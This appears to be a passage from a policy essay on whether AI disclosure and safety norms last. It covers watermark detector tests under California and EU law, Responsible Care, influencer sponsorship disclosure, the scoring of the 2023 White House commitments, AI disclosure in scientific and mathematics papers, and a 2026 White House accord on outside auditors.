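In August, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, tested whether AI companies were meeting their new duties. They chose thirteen companies that seemed to exceed California's threshold of a million users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Grok and TikTok. Seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Across 243 tests, only one company's detector correctly identified all the images made by that company's own generator.

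The missing tools matter because outsiders often can't read a company's watermark without its detector. They are stronger evidence of a breach in California than in Europe, because California's duties applied at once, while companies with existing products in the EU had until 2 December to make their output detectable. Now that this deadline has passed, a repeat of the test would measure compliance with both laws. Indicator used outside estimates of web traffic to decide which companies the Californian law covered, so a company near the threshold could dispute its inclusion, but Google and Meta could hardly do so.

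### What the laws took from the pledges, and what they changed

Much of the new law makes voluntary practices mandatory. California and the EU now require the marks and checking tools that seven companies promised the White House in 2023. The EU's code calls for the same combination of C2PA-style metadata and watermark that OpenAI had adopted for its images three weeks earlier. The EU's guidelines exclude clearly unrealistic scenes, such as elephants driving cars, from the definition of a deep fake, much as YouTube exempts a ride on a unicorn. Like C2PA, the code makes more detailed information about a file's origin optional, so a file can meet its requirements without showing viewers who made it or what changed.

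The laws also influenced companies. Google added its "How this ad was made" panel on 9 July 2026, 24 days before Article 50 took effect, and introduced its declaration setting for advertisers the same month. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, but Google was already marking its files. Companies that had held out provide better evidence. Indicator found that some publicly committed to watermarking only after the California and EU laws applied, despite three years of pledges by their competitors.

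The EU's law is weakest on platforms, where the audits found most failures. Its guidelines only "encourage" platforms to preserve marks and make them identifiable, although a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to manage risks from AI content. In the earlier worked example, displaying every recognised mark helped more than marking every file. China and India already make platforms responsible for labels, and California will do so from January 2027. Large platforms there will have to look for standard provenance data, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered a file, and stop knowingly removing it.

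## When voluntary norms last

The new laws leave a good deal to voluntary rules. Scientists who draft papers with a chatbot, private individuals in the EU who post fakes for fun, and campaigns in about twenty American states are usually not legally required to disclose their use of AI. AI companies' safety promises to the White House are also voluntary. Some voluntary rules last for decades, while people ignore others from the start.

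### Five conditions

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study published in 2000, describe a long disagreement over whether an industry can police itself. Many economists expect companies to sign a code and then ignore it unless they face penalties. Other scholars think that embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good practice can be enough. Together with Bicchieri's work on norms, this research points to five conditions that make a voluntary rule more likely to last:

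1. Violations can be seen. An outsider who picks a case at random can find out whether the person or company complied, without their help and soon enough to matter.
2. Violators pay. The chance of exposure multiplied by its cost is greater than the gain from breaking the rule, as in the earlier example of two campaigns.
3. Compliance serves the complier. She would gain something by complying even if nobody else did.
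4. Few actors must agree. So few parties account for most of the conduct that each can keep track of the others. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups need sanctions to stop members from free riding, whereas in a small group one member may care enough about the result to bear most of the cost.
5. Prestige attaches to complying. People whose opinion she values think better of her than of an equal who breaks the rule. If compliers advertise what they do, this condition probably holds.

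Prestige for complying is different from prestige for signing up, and the chemical industry's best-known pledge offered mostly the second kind.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for the conduct of the worst. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership.

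The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not how much pollution they had to cut, and a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

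King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. They found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies. Members also tended to be dirtier than their competitors to begin with, so membership was on average a misleading sign of a clean company.

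Comparing members with non-members could miss a benefit of Responsible Care if the program raised the public's expectations of every chemical company, because non-members would then have improved too. But Lenox thought the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways voluntary programmes fail. In adverse selection, poor performers join to hide among better ones. In moral hazard, members relax once they have joined. In free riding, firms benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All three depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad, and a shared badge makes members harder to tell apart.

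By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King concludes there that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need impartial evaluation. The American nuclear industry had both. Its self-regulatory body twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

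### Hidden sponsors

Conditions for sustaining a disclosure norm are much worse among paid influencers than in a trade association. The marketing scholars Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of influencers' sponsored posts were not disclosed as such. The share fell only slightly as enforcement became stricter. In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it.

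Followers can't see the contract between a brand and an influencer, and both parties may prefer it that way. There are also far too many influencers for them to watch one another. Disclosure rates are low even though many influencers are legally required to disclose, which suggests that a law requiring AI labels would also do little if nobody could see who was breaking it.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

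The 2023 White House commitments on AI involved far fewer parties. Eight more companies joined the original seven that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, up to the end of 2024.

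The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had the six highest scores. Peer pressure in a small group may explain their high scores, but they were also among the richest companies on the list.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it, and others hardly develop models. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders can't check this promise than that companies broke it.

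Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which came with no way to monitor them. They recommend precise wording, promises that suit each company's business, and a public progress report, perhaps after six months. Unlike the scores, a report could also show whether a company changed its conduct because of its promise.

### Journals with rules that few authors follow

Few scientific papers disclose AI use, even though scientific publishing seems better suited to a disclosure norm. Authors sign their work, colleagues read it closely, and editors can refuse a paper that breaks the rules. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. Of the 75,172 papers the study searched, all published since 2023, 76 (0.1%) disclosed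 it.

The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI-assisted writing for every one that disclosed it. These signs grew as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, close to the share of journals that have one, so the policies seem to have made little difference to disclosure.

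The study probably undercounts disclosures. He and Bu looked in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for a declaration elsewhere. Many policies were also new. The study's method can't separate a paper that a chatbot wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, and authors may not realise that they should disclose corrections. But other researchers have found similar gaps between use and disclosure. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that only 0.81% of astronomy papers in 2025 disclosed AI use, or about one for every 66 that showed signs of it. Its estimate of AI use depends on how common the words chatbots overuse would be today without chatbots, which nobody can observe.

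How a publisher asks for disclosure seems to affect how often authors disclose AI use. According to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), the share of engineering articles with a disclosure rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025, with most of the disclosures in one publisher's journals. Elsevier, a large publisher, asks authors for a separate declaration. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham found in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) that 34 of the top 50 journals had an AI policy only on their publisher's website, where submitting authors could easily miss it. He also questions what decision a disclosure is meant to inform.

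Even a clear request for disclosure is not enough if people fear the consequences of answering. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) cites a study at King's Business School in which 74% of students left blank the AI declaration on a compulsory coursework coversheet. Students compared completing it to admitting plagiarism. Researchers may have similar worries. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that a bare statement of AI use can lead readers to doubt a paper before they learn how its author checked the work.

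Even authors who disclose AI use often leave out what colleagues most consistently expect, a statement that the authors take responsibility for the result. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* reports that this was missing from 98% of the AI statements at one computer science conference and 77% at another.

### Why mathematicians began to disclose

Mathematics moved much faster. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new papers on the preprint site arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In mid-September the Belgian mathematician Hendrik De Bie opened all 152 new papers in two fields. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, counted 67 with an AI statement, of which 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself and six declared that the authors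 had used none. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

These percentages measure how many papers disclose, which depends both on how many authors use AI and on how many of those are open about it. If u is the share of papers that use AI and c is the share of those that disclose it, then

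share disclosing = u × c

Because u can't be greater than 1, c must be at least as large as the share of papers that disclose. If half of all papers disclose, at least half of those that use AI disclose it, even if every mathematician now uses it. Increased use alone could explain the rise between April and August only if no more than 16% of papers already used AI in April. If more did, c was below 0.04 / 0.16 = 25% in April and at least 25% in August, so openness must have grown too.

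The contrast with astronomy is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because mathematicians are mostly declaring help with proofs, while the astronomy study detected help with prose. De Bie thinks authors often have no obligation to mention language editing, and mathematicians who credit a model for a lemma may not mention using one to edit their writing.

That difference may also be the main reason disclosure took hold. Help with a proof affects who deserves credit for the result. An author who hides it is claiming an idea that isn't theirs, and a colleague might discover this by asking the same model the same question. Biologists, who like other scientists are used to naming the instruments behind a result, behave similarly. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly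 as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

Mathematicians should also have less to lose by admitting AI use. Readers can check a proof line by line whoever found it, so they need to trust the author less than readers of a dismissal letter do.

AI also became prestigious in mathematics during 2026. In emails to authors, De Bie mentioned that month's news of an AI breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. These high-status adopters advertise their use of AI, whereas the White House declined to say what it had done to an arrest photograph.

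Finally, some mathematicians told their colleagues what they expected. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls for full disclosure of AI tools. In Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*, Rodrigo Ochigame said this might be the declaration's easiest recommendation to carry out. De Bie emailed authors about all 152 papers, thanking those who had included a statement and asking the others to add one. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement. In Bicchieri's terms, he was telling people directly what a member of their reference network thought they ought to do.

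The declaration, the news and better models all arrived within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The practice is also too new to count as durable. Some authors refuse to name the model they used, and supporters of disclosure are already asking for it to be mandatory. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will make AI statements obligatory for new submissions by the end of the year. According to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, arXiv bans authors for one year if they clearly failed to check what a model wrote, then accepts their papers only after a reputable venue has. This penalty does not apply to authors who check a model's output but don't disclose that they used it.

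### Four kinds of disclosure against the conditions

| Condition | Platform labels | Provenance marks | Campaign pledges | Scientific disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations can be seen | Partly: testers can upload AI files, but viewers can't spot a missing label | Partly: anyone can look for a manifest, but a watermark needs the right detector | Weak: a good AI scene looks like ordinary footage | Weak: word counts reveal use across a field, not by one author |
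| Violators pay | Weak: mostly bad publicity | Weak until August 2026, when fines became possible in California and the EU | Weak: loyal supporters forgive | Weak: silence is hard to prove |
| Compliance serves the complier | Weak: labels may put viewers off | Partly: a company can recognise its own output | Weak: sponsors fear that a label will hurt them | Mixed: stigma for help with writing, protection of credit in mathematics |
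| Few actors must agree | Strong: a handful of large platforms | Partly: a few popular generators, but many smaller ones | Weak in the US, stronger among German parties | Partly: a few publishers set the forms, but every author must fill them in |
| Prestige attaches to complying | Weak: platforms get little credit for a label | Partly: companies advertise that they have joined C2PA | Weak: some supporters enjoy defiance | Weak in most fields, strong for now in mathematics |

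These ratings are judgements, and four practices are too few to test five conditions, but the ratings fit the record fairly well. Provenance marks rate highest, and the largest AI companies do mark their images. Campaign pledges rate lowest, and most of the AI ads that researchers found had no disclaimer. Platform labels rate in between. Having few actors helped less than Olson's argument might suggest, since the five platforms could have copied one another's software but didn't.

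Mathematics is the exception, because disclosure spread there with little policing. Credit and prestige seem to have been enough to encourage it, but both depend on AI help being noteworthy. If every paper uses AI, disclosing it may come to seem as unnecessary as mentioning a spelling checker. Following De Bie's advice to state explicitly when a paper used no AI would help, because a missing statement would then stand out.

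### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, after officials met the companies, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

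The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting deadlines. Anyone can check in January whether all six companies have named their auditors as promised. With only six signatories, each can also watch the others.

But a promise to hire an auditor covers only inputs, like the codes of Responsible Care, so a company can keep it without becoming any safer. The deadlines make this more likely. The auditors are due by 31 December and the minimum standards for controls by 31 January, so a company may choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the audit must cover. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out, but her question needs an answer, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.

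Companies aren't fined for missing a deadline, and the closest thing to a penalty is the possibility of a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the framework into binding regulation. King's work suggests that such a threat can discipline members, although it will stop working if companies decide that the government isn't serious. Prestige is a weaker incentive, because the companies received most of it at the signing ceremony, before they had done anything.

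Some lessons from AI labels don't apply to the accord. Indicator could test platforms by uploading 516 posts and counting the labels, but no journalist can lawfully test the security of a company's model weights. Outsiders will see much less of the accord's results unless the auditors publish them. Average compliance is also a less useful measure. If one platform in five ignores its labelling rules, the other four still inform their users, whereas a single developer that loses control of a dangerous model could cause harm that five careful competitors can't undo. But the example set by high-status people matters less among six companies under contract to auditors than among millions of people deciding whether to label a picture.

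### Standards and promises

Optimists can point out that, because of earlier voluntary work, legislators in California and the EU could demand marks that companies already knew how to make. On six of the eight White House commitments of 2023, Wang and colleagues gave at least one company a full score, which suggests that most of the promises were feasible. Journalists could also hold companies to their public promises. Responsible Care became stricter after researchers measured its results, and He and Bu think that journal policies may be slowly moving some authors towards openness.

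Sceptics can answer that companies often make promises to avoid laws. The trade association behind Responsible Care was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. The first legal duties in California and the EU came three years after the 2023 White House pledge on watermarks, and most AI images in a test on Instagram still went unlabelled in March 2026. The pledge didn't produce the C2PA standard either, since the coalition had published its first version 18 months earlier.

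The record supports the sceptics' doubts about promises and the optimists' confidence in standards. Engineers from competing companies agreed on a file format because each company could use it without trusting the others. Promises to use it consistently were much less reliable until a law backed them. On that evidence, the January standards matter more than the December hiring. If they set requirements that a company can fail, a legislature could later write them into law, as California and the EU did with watermarks. If they are as vague as the chemical industry's call for "ongoing reduction of wastes", even an honest auditor will be unable to measure compliance.
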